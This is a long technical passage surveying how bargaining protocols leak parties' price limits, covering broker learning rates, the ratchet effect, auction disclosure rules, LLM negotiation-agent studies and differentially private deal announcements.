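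A deposit that parties forfeit only if they refuse to honour a yes costs honest parties less. To stop a party from backing out, the deposit must be larger than what the party would lose by completing the deal. A buyer with a true limit of 30 who probes at 64 might have to pay 34 more than the good is worth to it, so a deposit of 20 would not be enough. Even a large deposit doesn't discourage low offers, because the seller refuses most of them and the buyer then gets its money back. The deposit therefore works best alongside a cap.

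Locking the inputs is the best defence against restarts. Each party commits to one number at the start, usually by publishing an encrypted version that it can't later change, and the protocol uses that number in every run. If the rule involves no randomness and neither number changes, every run has the same outcome, so further runs reveal nothing new. Colluders can each lock a different number, so j of them can still learn up to j × log₂(m) bits. Locking also prevents an honest buyer from changing its limit when circumstances change. The seller's number doesn't need to stay locked for as long as the buyer's, because a limit that moves between runs is harder to find by halving.

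### Curious agents and forced trades

Some negotiators may care more about information than about the deal. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, model automated agents that exchange price proposals, each proposal being better for the other side than the agent's last one. Either side can walk away at any time. The paper describes three types of agent:

- An uncurious agent cares only about the price.
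- A secretive agent dislikes revealing information. As a buyer, it becomes willing to pay less with every proposal it makes, and it counts a failed negotiation as a loss because it has revealed information for nothing.
- A curious agent values what it learns. As a buyer, it becomes willing to pay more as it collects information, and it benefits even from a failure, so a good strategy for it is to prolong the talks and then reject the deal.

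Buron and colleagues propose three changes to the protocol. The first is matching, in which a trusted third party collects both limits and allows bargaining only if a deal is viable. The second caps the number of proposals, which the third party passes on simultaneously so that neither side gains by going last. The third forces a trade if the talks fail after a successful match. The buyer pays the maximum it declared, the seller receives the minimum it declared, and the community keeps the difference as a penalty.

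The simulations averaged each result over 10,000 random pairs of agents, with a maximum of 500 messages. On its own, this cap helped little. It reduced the welfare of uncurious agents by 10% because it ended long negotiations that might have succeeded. It also raised the welfare of curious agents by about 10% when they faced secretive ones, because more talks ended in rejection and the curious agents kept what they had learned without giving anything in return.

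Matching was more effective. It doubled the welfare of uncurious agents, turned the average loss of secretive agents into a gain of about the same size, and reduced the welfare of curious agents by a sixth. All three changes together quadrupled the welfare of uncurious agents, because the threat of a forced trade made both sides concede sooner. Secretive agents then gained about three times what they had originally lost, while curious agents were still only a sixth worse off than under the ordinary protocol. The agents followed preset formulas for making concessions and declared their limits honestly, so the simulations don't show how agents might learn to exploit the new rules.

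Forcing a trade makes it costly to lie to get matched. Suppose a curious buyer with a true limit of 90 declares 120 so that it can bargain with more sellers. If it walks away after being matched, it has to pay 120 for something worth 90 to it. But Buron and colleagues concede that the rules may not discourage the opposite lie. A buyer who declares 50 will be matched only with sellers whose limits are 50 or less, so it is certain of a good price if matched. It also learns from each match or refusal whether that seller's limit is 50 or less.

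The penalty can also fall on honest parties. If a buyer with a limit of 90 and a seller with a limit of 60 can't agree, the buyer pays 90, the seller receives 60, and the community takes the whole gain of 30. Neither party is worse off than if it had walked away, provided its limit hasn't changed. A buyer whose limit fell to 70 during the talks would lose 20 by paying 90. The community must also keep the size of the penalty secret, because a buyer who paid 90 and learned that the penalty was 30 would know that the seller's limit was 60.

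## Learning from many deals, and how negotiators respond

A buyer who keeps making offers to one seller can find that seller's limit by halving the range of possible limits with each offer. A broker who serves thousands of different buyers and sellers instead learns how limits vary among them. Each customer may reveal only about one bit of information and never return, but the broker bases the next customer's price on what all the earlier ones accepted or refused.

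### How quickly a broker learns

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure this learning by how much the broker loses while it learns. In each of T rounds, a new buyer and a new seller arrive, each with a secret limit between 0 and 1. The broker posts a price, and the two trade if both accept it. The gain from a trade is the buyer's limit minus the seller's. The broker's regret is the total gain from posting the best single price in every round, minus the total gain it achieves. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

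Suppose first that both parties report their limits after each round. The broker can then post whichever price would have done best so far. After t rounds, its estimates are off by about 1/√t, and over T rounds these errors add up to a regret of order √T. No method can improve on that rate. The parties have no reason to lie, because each price depends only on reports from earlier rounds and each party takes part in only one round.

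With ordinary posted prices, the broker sees only whether each side accepts. It can't observe the gain even when a trade goes through, so it has to work it out indirectly. If the two limits are independent, the expected gain at a price p is the sum of two parts:

- the chance that the seller accepts p, times the average amount by which the buyer's limit exceeds p (counting zero if it doesn't);
- the chance that the buyer accepts p, times the average amount by which the seller's limit is below p (again counting zero if it isn't).

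The broker can learn the two chances by posting p repeatedly. The two averages depend on how people respond to other prices, so the broker must first post random prices across the whole range. For example, if 12% of these prices are above p and acceptable to the buyer, the buyer's average excess over p is 0.12.

Posting random prices loses trades. Doing so for n rounds loses up to about n, and the remaining error loses about 1/√n in each later round, for a total of roughly n + T/√n over T rounds. The best choice of n is of order T^(2/3), and so is the resulting regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 10,000, compared with 1,000 when the parties report their limits. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate either, by constructing markets in which every price that reveals what the broker needs to know is a bad price for trading.

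Keeping the limits secret therefore slows the broker down. The broker can still find the best price eventually from two yes-or-no answers per pair of strangers, provided that the two limits are independent and neither is too concentrated around particular values.

### What the answers leave hidden

If the limits are not independent, the broker may never find the best price. Here is a simplified version of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' counterexample, using the scale from 1 to 128. In each market, the three pairs are equally likely.

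| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit in market A | Buyer's limit in market B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 88 |
| 40 | 120 | 56 |
| 72 | 88 | 120 |

The two markets pair the same sellers and buyers differently. At any price, the chances that both accept, that only the seller accepts and that only the buyer accepts are the same in both markets, so the broker can't learn which market it is in from any number of answers. But the best price is 48 in market A and 80 in market B, each with an average gain of 42.7. Posting the other market's best price reduces the average gain to 32. The broker can only guess which to post, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

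This problem is realistic because buyers' and sellers' limits often move together, as in a house sale. The condition on concentration matters less in practice. In the counterexample for that condition, every pair trades at one exact price, and about half fail at any other price. No broker can find an arbitrary real number exactly, but a broker who posts prices in whole cents could find the right price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices.

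A confidential protocol might announce only whether a deal took place, not who refused. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this single bit is not enough for a broker who posts one price to both sides, even if the limits are independent and well spread out, but that it is enough if the broker can quote the buyer a higher price than the seller and keep the difference. To evaluate a price of 60, the broker quotes 60 to the seller and a random higher price to the buyer. The buyer accepts more of these prices the further its limit is above 60, so the broker can estimate the buyer's average excess over 60 from the frequency of deals. The broker then quotes 60 to the buyer and a random lower price to the seller to estimate the seller's side. This works even when the limits are correlated, because the broker measures both sides' responses together.

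| What the broker sees | Limits | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | Any fixed distribution | √T |
| Each side's answer to one price | Independent and spread out | T^(2/3) |
| Each side's answer to one price | Correlated | T |
| Deal or no deal at one price | Independent and spread out | T |
| Deal or no deal at two prices | Spread out, possibly correlated | At most about T^(3/4) |

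A protocol meant to protect its users as a group should therefore hide which side refused and prevent the operator from quoting different prices to the two sides.

All these rates assume that the distribution of limits stays the same. If limits can change arbitrarily between rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T even when everyone reports their limit. Azar, Fiat and Fusco (2022), in *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade*, set the broker an easier target, a fixed fraction of the best single price's gain. A broker with one price and yes-or-no answers can't guarantee any fraction. With two prices, it can approach one half, even if it sees only whether a deal took place. No broker can guarantee more than half, even with full reports.

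### The ratchet effect

The broker's customers can answer honestly because they leave after one round. A seller who expects the same buyer to return has to consider how today's answer will affect later prices.

Suppose a buyer plans five weekly orders of a component it values at 128. The seller's limit is its cost, which is equally likely to be 50 or 75. The buyer will pay 60 a week if it knows the cost is 50, and 80 otherwise. In the first week, it offers 60 to test the seller's limit.

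A seller who thinks only about this week accepts if its cost is 50 and refuses if it is 75. Either way, the buyer learns the cost, which is one bit of information. The buyer earns an average of 266 over the five weeks, compared with 240 if it paid 80 every week.

But a seller with a cost of 50 who thinks ahead will refuse. Accepting would earn it 10 a week, or 50 in total, while refusing would earn it nothing this week and 30 in each of the next four, or 120. Both kinds of seller now refuse, so the buyer learns nothing from the probe, loses a week's trade and earns only 192. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after planned economies in which a factory that beat its quota got a higher one the next year.

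The buyer can't get this information by making a higher first offer. A seller with a cost of 50 would accept the first offer only if it were at least 130, which is more than the component is worth to the buyer. A seller with a cost of 75 would also accept 130, so the buyer would learn nothing from the answer. In the last week, the seller has no future prices to protect and would accept 60 if its cost were 50. But by then the buyer does better by offering 80, which earns it 48 for certain, than by offering 60, which earns it 68 half the time.

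Outcomes are therefore less informative when the parties expect to meet again. A buyer who overlooks this and treats the first refusal as honest will conclude that the seller's cost is 75 when it may well be 50. A seller whose cost is 50 hides it by giving up a trade at 60 in the first week, which would have benefited both parties.

### Price floors based on past bids

If the allegations in the Texas lawsuit over Google's personalised minimum prices are true, bidders had the same reason to hold back. The states' complaint of January 2022, which Haupt and Hitzig quote, alleged that Google had encouraged advertisers to bid their true value and then secretly used those bids against them. These were second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding your true value is the best strategy in a single second-price auction, but it may not be if a high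 bid today raises your minimum price tomorrow.

The allegation concerns bids, particularly losing bids, rather than outcomes. Suppose an advertiser bids 60 and the winner pays 70. The auctioneer, who sees the bids, knows that the advertiser's value is 60. Someone who saw only the outcome would know only that it was at most 70. With secure computation, Google could still have set minimum prices from each advertiser's wins and losses, but it would have needed many auctions to learn what it could learn from a single bid.

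Haupt and Hitzig propose a standard called contextual privacy, under which the auctioneer may learn only what it needs to determine the result. A descending auction meets this standard. The price falls until someone accepts it, so the losers never have to say what they would have paid. A second-price auction fails if the auctioneer can only ask bidders yes-or-no questions one at a time, but passes if the auctioneer can also ask how many bidders would pay a given price without learning which ones.

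### What to tell the next trading partner

A seller may also want to pass on what it has learned about a customer to another company. Calzolari and Pavan (2005), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, study a buyer who deals with one seller and then another. The first seller chooses in advance what it will disclose to the second, and may charge for it. Calzolari and Pavan prove that the first seller earns the most by disclosing nothing, whatever the second would pay, if three conditions hold:

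- The first seller has no stake in how much the second one sells.
- Buyers who value the first product highly also tend to value the second highly.
- The value of the second product to the buyer doesn't depend on whether it bought the first.

The first seller benefits from keeping what it learns about buyers private, because a buyer who knows the seller will share that information is more expensive to deal with. Suppose the second product is worth 100 to 60% of buyers and 40 to the rest. Without the information, the second seller charges 100 and earns an average of 60 per buyer. If it knew each buyer's value, it would charge that amount and earn an average of 76, so the information is worth 16 per buyer.

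The first seller can get that information only from the buyers. A high-value buyer who poses as a low-value one would save 60 on the second product. To keep high-value buyers honest, the first seller would have to offer each one a deal better by 60, which costs 36 per buyer on average. It can't recover that cost by charging low-value buyers for the discount they will get, because a price of 40 leaves them with no gain. The second condition matters because high-value buyers already have a reason to understate their interest in the first product, and disclosure gives them another.

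If any of the conditions fails, disclosure can be the better policy, even if the second seller pays nothing for it. A first seller who earns commission on the second's sales might accept the extra cost. If the buyers who care least about the first product care most about the second, disclosure can weaken buyers' incentive to lie. If the products complement each other, the first seller may want the second to know who has bought, so that the second offers those customers a lower price. Buyers sometimes gain from disclosure too.

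The result also depends on the first seller keeping its promise. Calzolari and Pavan assume it will, and suggest that certification companies could help customers trust it. A protocol that never shows the first seller the buyer's figures would be a stronger guarantee. But privacy in their model means the second seller doesn't even find out whether the buyer bought the first product, which is impossible if the outcome is public.

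Some outcomes have to be public. Dworczak (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets*, identifies what an auctioneer can publish without giving bidders a reason to lie. To win an auction, a bidder has to beat a threshold, such as a rival's bid or a minimum price. Under what Dworczak calls a cutoff rule, any announcement about the winner depends only on that threshold, not on the winner's own bid.

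Suppose two companies bid 90 and 70 for a machine, and the winner must later bargain with a supplier of parts for it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the losing bid of 70, and the auctioneer can announce that price. The supplier learns that the winner was willing to pay at least 70, but the winner couldn't have changed the announcement by bidding 80 or 100. If the winner instead paid its own bid, announcing the price would reveal its bid of 90 to the supplier. The winner would then have an extra reason to bid less, to seem willing to pay less.

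Dworczak proves that, under a mild condition, suitable payments can make honesty worthwhile under any cutoff rule, whatever happens after the auction. Under any other rule, some later interaction would make bidders lie. In a sale between two parties, a posted price is a cutoff rule because neither party's number affects it, but a midpoint price is not. Publishing the posted price may still be pointless, because when only one party's report matters, there is always an optimal cutoff rule that discloses nothing. The designer can achieve the same effect by choosing how to set the threshold.

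Some later dealings make it impossible to disclose anything more. Suppose the winner plans to resell the machine, which is worth either 40 or 100 to it. A resale buyer will offer 50 if it thinks the machine is worth 40 to the owner, and 110 if it thinks the machine is worth 100. An owner who values it at 40 gains 60 from seeming to value it at 100. An owner who does value it at 100 gains only 10, because it would have refused 50. The first owner would therefore pay any fee that the second would pay to have its value announced as 100, so a resale buyer could learn nothing from the announcement. Dworczak (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets*, a companion paper with the same main title, proves this for a model in which everyone gets the good and those who value it least gain most from seeming to value it highly. In the opposite case, where those who value it most gain most from seeming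 to value it highly, the seller can publish even their exact values without giving them a reason to lie.

### What AI negotiators learn

AI agents could make it easier to study a counterpart over many deals, but just showing an agent its past negotiations may not help it much. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the same sale 20 times, with a seller's cost of 43 and a buyer's budget of 63. The agents could see the earlier negotiations and had instructions to learn from them. In most of the 49 combinations of bargaining styles tested, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

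Liu and colleagues then added opponent simulation. Before each move, the agent drafts five messages based on different strategies. A second model, which has learned from the earlier negotiations, plays the counterpart and simulates the rest of the conversation for each draft. The agent sends the draft that led to the best simulated result. The table shows how much this added to the average reward score of three models, compared with the effect of letting them think for longer.

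| Model | Simulation, as buyer | Simulation, as seller | Longer thinking, as buyer | Longer thinking, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 | +10.0 | +18.5 | −0.4 | +11.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +4.8 | +14.7 | No thinking mode | No thinking mode |

The gains for Claude are small relative to their margins of error, which are 1.5 and 2.1. The simulated counterpart became more accurate as the history grew. The method still worked when the seller's cost changed before every negotiation, so the agent must have been learning how the seller bargained, not just its limit. A seller who changes its limit between deals can therefore still reveal information through its habits. However, these agents saw every offer and message, which is much more than they would see under a confidential protocol.

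A negotiator who knows what a counterpart wants may not profit from it. In Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues' *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale. Agents who had to infer the other side's priorities from the conversation did so better than chance. Others received a ranked list of those priorities and soon described them accurately in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the best possible deal, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be chance, but the seller clearly didn't benefit. It tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

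Stronger models can exploit a limit if they know it exactly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test called TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times with a simulated counterpart that had a hidden limit, a hidden level of urgency and a hidden bargaining stance. The models had to state their beliefs about all three as they negotiated. The main measure of inference averages the errors in these three beliefs, so it doesn't show how well a model inferred the limit alone. Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error, at 0.212, followed by GLM-5.1 at 0.218 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.222. GPT-5.5 scored 0.228, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error, at 0.271.

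The leading models' beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds of offers, mainly because the models misjudged the counterpart's stance. More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals. Grok captured 60% of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some models extra information and measured how much it narrowed the gap between their profits and those of a near-optimal computed strategy. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics, based on the conversation so far, closed only 1% of the gap. When it received the actual characteristics, including the exact limit, it earned more than the computed strategy. For Grok, the correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap and the actual characteristics closed another 82%. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either. A partial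 leak may therefore do little harm against current AI negotiators, but a pricing rule that reveals the exact limit, such as the midpoint rule, could be costly against the better ones.

AI agents also give their counterparts a new way to learn from strangers' deals, because thousands of people may use the same model. TERMS-Bench found that bargaining style differed much more between models than it did when one model faced different types of counterpart. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026, July version) found similar consistency in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, buyers took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The split also depended on users' instructions, and the level of patience specified in each agent's prompt affected it far more than the other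 factors that the experiment varied.

A company that has negotiated many times with a model acting for other people could use what it has learned against a new customer who uses the same model, even if that customer has revealed nothing before. If the company knows how the model turns a limit into an opening offer, it can work backward from the offer to the customer's limit, as a buyer can from a seller's ask.

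## Randomising a single outcome to protect a limit

When a rule is fixed, the counterpart can rule out every limit that would have led to a different outcome. If the rule is designed to give the wrong answer sometimes, any limit might have led to any outcome, so the counterpart can't rule any out. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. Computer scientists developed it so that an organisation could publish statistics about many people without exposing any one of them, whereas a negotiation has only two people's data.

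### A bound on every inference

Suppose a protocol announces either "deal" or "no deal". Write Pr(z | s, b) for the chance that it announces z when the seller submits s and the buyer submits b. The rule is ε-differentially private for the seller's limit if, for every outcome z, every buyer's number b and every two seller's limits s and s′,

Pr(z | s, b) ≤ e^ε × Pr(z | s′, b).

The same condition with the roles exchanged protects the buyer. If ε is 0, the outcome can't depend on the limit. If ε is 1, one limit can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely as another limit would. If ε is 5, the factor can be as high as 148, which gives little protection.

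Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues show in *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) that, under this condition, an outcome can multiply an observer's odds of one secret value against another by at most e^ε, whatever those odds were at the start. If a buyer thought 60 and 90 equally likely to be the seller's limit, no outcome at ε = 1 could make the buyer more than about 73% sure of either.

Their proof assumes that the observer knows of no link between one person's data and another's. This matters for an outsider watching a house sale, where a high limit for the seller suggests a high limit for the buyer. Each limit can change the outcome's probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so the outsider's odds can shift by a factor of up to e^(2ε). The buyer doesn't have this problem, because it knows its own limit and has already allowed for any link.

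A looser version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. This allows outcomes that are possible under one limit but impossible under another. Such an outcome rules out the second limit, so δ is normally kept very small. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2022) uses this version and applies it to everything a party sees during a protocol, not just the final outcome.

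### Randomised response

The simplest private rule is randomised response. The protocol checks whether a deal is viable, announces the true answer with probability p, and otherwise announces the opposite. The seller hears "deal" with probability p if their limit makes the deal viable, and with probability 1 − p if their limit is too high. The definition requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − p), so p can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

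At ε = 1, the announcement is right 73% of the time, so the parties lose 27% of viable deals and the protocol announces a deal in 27% of unviable cases. In return, a buyer who submits 64 learns an average of 0.16 bits about the seller's limit instead of 1 bit. Without randomisation, a buyer who submits 120 and hears "no deal" would be certain that the seller's limit is above 120. With it, the buyer's probability for that rises only from 6% to 15%.

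Neither party must learn whether the protocol reported the true outcome, so neither can be allowed to make the random choice alone. Each can enter a random number into the secure computation, which uses their sum to make the choice. As long as one party picks its number at random, the other can't predict or control the result.

Each party could instead randomise its own data before sending it, but this is much less accurate when there are many answers to combine. Suppose two companies each mark 100 contract clauses as acceptable or not, and want to know how closely their answers match without revealing any single answer. For this kind of task, Haitner and colleagues give an error of order √n/ε if one side randomises its answers and sends them, which is about 10 for n = 100 clauses and ε = 1, ignoring constant factors. If a trusted server holds both lists and adds noise once at the end, the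 error is of order 1/ε, or about 1.

Earlier researchers had proved that two parties can't close most of this gap if the guarantee must hold against an observer with unlimited computing power. They can get the smaller error by using secure computation to imitate the server, but the guarantee then holds only against observers with realistic computers. Haitner and colleagues prove that two strangers could use any two-party protocol that does substantially better than the limit to agree on a secret key over a public line, so any such protocol requires some form of public-key cryptography.

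### All limits, or only neighbouring ones

The definition above protects limits of 1 and 128 from being told apart as strongly as it protects limits of 60 and 61. A designer can choose a weaker guarantee by applying the bound only to limits one unit apart. Doudalis and colleagues mention Blowfish privacy, a family of definitions that similarly changes which data the guarantee treats as neighbouring.

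Protection then weakens as limits get further apart, because limits k units apart are k steps from each other and the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε at 0.1 per unit, the factor is 2.72 for limits 10 units apart and 148 for limits 50 units apart. The counterpart may learn roughly where the limit lies, but not its exact value.

The protocol can be more accurate in return. With ε at 0.1 per unit, a rule that treats both answers alike can be wrong 48% of the time when the two limits are equal, with the error rate falling by about a tenth for each unit of difference between them. When the buyer's limit is 20 above the seller's, the announcement is wrong 6% of the time.

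The right version depends on what the counterpart already knows. If recent sales on the same street show roughly what a house will fetch, only the seller's exact limit is still secret, and protecting neighbouring values may be enough. But a seller who urgently needs money and would accept 20 for something most owners would sell at 100 needs protection across the whole range.

### The conflict with voluntary trade

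Randomised response sometimes announces a deal when the parties' limits don't meet. Binding the parties to that deal would force a loss on at least one of them. If they could withdraw instead, doing so would reveal that their limits don't meet, which the randomisation was meant to hide.

Suppose the protocol must never announce an unviable deal. If a buyer submits 90 and the seller's limit is 91, the chance of a deal must be zero. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is 0, the chance of a deal at any other seller limit is at most e^ε times zero, so even a seller with a limit of 1 can never trade with this buyer.

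The only protocol that is purely private for both parties and never forces a loss is one that never announces a deal. A larger ε doesn't change this, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Protecting only neighbouring limits doesn't change it either, because if the chance of a deal is zero when the seller's limit is 91, it must also be zero at 90, then at 89, and so on down to 1. No seller's limit is higher than 128, so for a buyer at 128 the result depends on protecting the buyer's limit as well. That buyer might have submitted 1 instead, and almost no seller could have traded with it then.

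Posted prices don't avoid the problem, because whether both sides accept still depends on their limits. An outsider could avoid it by covering the losses on unviable deals, but few outsiders would want to.

In *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade*, Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) keep trade voluntary by protecting past traders rather than current ones. Their broker learns a trading rule from the limits of past buyers and sellers, and differential privacy ensures that changing one past pair's limits would hardly change the probability of choosing any particular rule. The two people now trading see the price and accept or refuse it, and their answers reveal as much as before.

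### Letting the chance of a deal rise gradually

A small δ makes some voluntary deals possible, but very few if the guarantee covers all pairs of limits. Nearly every viable pair becomes unviable if one party's limit changes, so the chance of a deal can be at most δ, or 1% when δ is 0.01. Raising δ to 0.5 would allow half of viable deals, but would permit a 50% chance of an outcome that rules out some limits entirely.

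Protecting only neighbouring limits works much better. Let g be the joint surplus, which is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, and let p(g) be the highest chance of a deal at that surplus. Changing either limit by one unit changes g by one. The definition then gives three conditions:

- p(−1) = 0, because the deal isn't viable.
- p(g) ≤ e^ε × p(g − 1) + δ, from the "deal" outcome.
- 1 − p(g − 1) ≤ e^ε × (1 − p(g)) + δ, from the "no deal" outcome.

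The chance of a deal starts at zero and can rise at each step by as much as the last two conditions allow. When the limits are equal, it is δ. At a surplus of 1, it is e^ε × δ + δ, and so on. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second condition is tighter up to a surplus of 17, where the chance is 0.01 × (1 + e^0.1 + e^0.2 + … + e^1.7), or 48%. After that, the third condition is tighter.

| Joint surplus | Highest possible chance of a deal |
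|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 17 | 48% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 36 or more | 100% |

These figures follow from the definition, so better cryptography can't improve on them. The same recursion appears when a company wants to publish a list of search queries. The list must not include a query that nobody made, and including one that only one person made could expose that person. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Differentially private partition selection*, and *Lowering the cost of anonymization* derives the best rule first as a recursion and then as a formula. Under this rule, the probability of publishing a query is zero if no one made it and rises as fast as the definition allows with each additional user. A joint surplus of 17 corresponds to 18 users, because a surplus of 0 is already one step above an unviable deal.

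*Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) extends the result to a related definition that gives tighter bounds when several private computations are combined. The paper also proves that no rule can do better. If another rule had a higher probability at some point, there would be a first such point. One step earlier, its probability would be no higher than the best rule's, so it would have to rise by more than the definition allows.

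On the scale from 1 to 128, the rule in the table loses about 25% of viable deals but only 6% of the possible gain, because the deals that fail are mostly those worth little. It also does little to protect the seller's limit, since a buyer who submits 64 still learns an average of 0.78 bits, compared with 1 bit from an exact answer. A buyer who submits 120 and fails can rule out any limit below 85, because a limit that low would have guaranteed a deal, but still can't locate the limit precisely within the remaining range.

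This guarantee covers only the announcement. If the parties then trade at the midpoint, the price reveals both limits in full. Drawing a posted price at random from 1 to 128, and disclosing it only if both limits allow a sale, extends protection to the price. Raising the seller's limit from 60 to 61 changes the outcome only if the price is exactly 60, so neighbouring limits are protected with ε = 0 and δ = 1/128. However, this method sacrifices much more trade, since random posted prices complete only about a third of viable deals and capture about half the possible gain.

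### Refusing viable deals at random

A protocol can also announce "no deal" at random for some viable deals, but never announce a deal that isn't viable. This hides why a deal failed, just as the accidents that sometimes spoil viable deals do in practice.

If the protocol refuses 20% of viable deals, a buyer who submits 120 and fails should put the probability that the seller's limit is higher at only 25%, by the same calculation as for accidents. The failure provides 0.26 bits of information instead of 4.

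Doudalis and colleagues study this one-sided protection in databases where only some records are sensitive. One of their examples is a building that tracks its occupants, where the smokers' lounge is the only sensitive location. If the system refuses to give Bob's location only when he is in the lounge, a refusal reveals that he is there. The system should therefore also withhold his location some of the time when he is elsewhere. They prove that withholding non-sensitive records with probability e^(−ε) is enough. A refusal rate of 20% corresponds to ε = ln 5, or about 1.61. A failure can then multiply the odds that a limit is too high by at most 5. For the buyer at 120, the odds rise by exactly this factor, from 1:15 to 1:3.

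With stronger protection, the protocol would have to refuse more viable deals, 37% at ε = 1 and about 90% at ε = 0.1.

Random refusals protect the seller's limit only when the deal fails. When the deal goes through, the buyer still knows for certain that the seller's limit is at most 120. That may suit a seller with one item to sell, but it helps less if the seller expects to deal with the same buyer again.

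The table compares the rules when both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 128. The last column gives the probability that the seller's limit is above 120, as judged by a buyer who submitted 120 and heard "no deal". Before the negotiation, that probability was 6%.

| Rule | Viable deals announced | Share of possible gain | Unviable deals announced | Probability of a higher limit after failure |
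|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 73% | 46% if binding | 27% | 15% |
| 20% random refusals | 80% | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| Gradual rule, ε = 0.1 per unit, δ = 0.01 | 75% | 94% | 0% | 31% |

Randomised response achieves so little of the gain because losses on forced deals cancel much of the profit from viable ones. The gradual rule looks best on gain, but unlike the 20% refusals, it lets the buyer rule out all the lower limits after a failure. Uniform refusals also leave each party's best bid unchanged, because they reduce the expected profit from every bid by a fifth.

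### Replacing the function

Ah-Fat and Huth set a bound on how far the result may be from the true value, then look for the distortion within that bound that hides the most. In their 2018 work, the secure computation adds a random number to the result. They call this number a virtual input because it enters the computation like any other input but nobody knows its value. The parties could generate it jointly or get it from a central authority that sees none of their data.

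They prove that the gain in privacy is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of the random number. It can't be negative because the altered result depends on the inputs only through the original result, so it contains no additional information about them. Within these bounds, three kinds of noise with the same 2 bits of min-entropy protected the same input to different degrees.

In one example, three parties each hold a number from 1 to 30, and one of them, the attacker, wants to know whether another's number is odd or even. The result may be off by at most 1. Adding −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability leaves the attacker with 0.56 bits of uncertainty, which means it guesses correctly 68% of the time. The best noise the researchers found adds −1 with probability 0.30, 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.21, which raises the uncertainty to 0.77 bits and cuts the attacker's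 success rate to 59%.

Ah-Fat and Huth (2020), in *Protecting Private Inputs*, allow the distortion to depend on the result. If whole-number results may be off by at most Δ, the gain is at most log₂(2Δ + 1) bits. They call a function sparse if its result always moves by more than 2Δ when the inputs that nobody is attacking change. For sparse functions, when all inputs are equally likely, they prove that the best method uses no randomness and merges each group of nearby results into a single announced value.

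They also tested the idea on functions outside this class, using 1,000 random formulas with one targeted input and two others. Announcing the exact result left an average of 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the targeted input. The best noise that didn't depend on the result left 0.79 bits, and merging left 0.88. Noise of the kind common in differential privacy, cut off at the same maximum error, left 0.69 bits, but it gave the exact result 63% of the time, compared with 29% for merging.

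For a midpoint price, merging means rounding. Suppose the protocol announces 70 whenever the true midpoint is between 68 and 72. A buyer who submitted 90 then knows only that the seller's limit is between 46 and 54. This hides 3.2 of the 7 bits, the most that an error of up to 2 can hide, because midpoints come in steps of one half. The price is never more than 2 from the midpoint, so both parties can accept it whenever the joint surplus is at least 4. Unbounded noise could put the price outside one party's limit even when the surplus is large.

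The method can't help with a deal-or-no-deal announcement, because a yes-or-no answer can't be slightly wrong. It also gives no differential privacy, because the price always distinguishes neighbouring limits on either side of a group boundary. For example, a seller's limit of 54 always leads to a price of 70, while a limit of 55 never does.

### Does differential privacy fit secure computation?

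Ah-Fat and Huth give several reasons for thinking that it often doesn't. The most persuasive is that there are so few inputs. In a database of thousands, changing one record hardly affects an average, so a little noise hides the change. With only two inputs, changing one changes half the data, and they argue that a result that barely responds would have "extremely poor utility". The conflict with voluntary trade supports this, since the useful result there disappears altogether.

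Ah-Fat and Huth also object that differential privacy typically tolerates large errors as long as they are rare, which might be unacceptable in an auction or an election. They compare two kinds of noise using a patient whose test gives a score from 1 to 100, where anything above 50 means infection. One kind usually leaves the score unchanged but could occasionally move it anywhere, so every patient runs a small risk of a wrong diagnosis. The other moves the score by at most 1, so it causes a wrong diagnosis for a third of the patients who score 50 or 51 and for nobody else. They think reasonable patients could prefer either.

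Their other objections to differential privacy are weaker. They point out that it doesn't model what attackers believe, whereas their method does, but this means its guarantee holds whatever the attacker believes. Their best noise depends on everyone sharing the same publicly known beliefs about the inputs, so a buyer with inside information about the seller could learn more than they calculated. They concede that an attacker who can work out the noise in advance might also choose its input accordingly.

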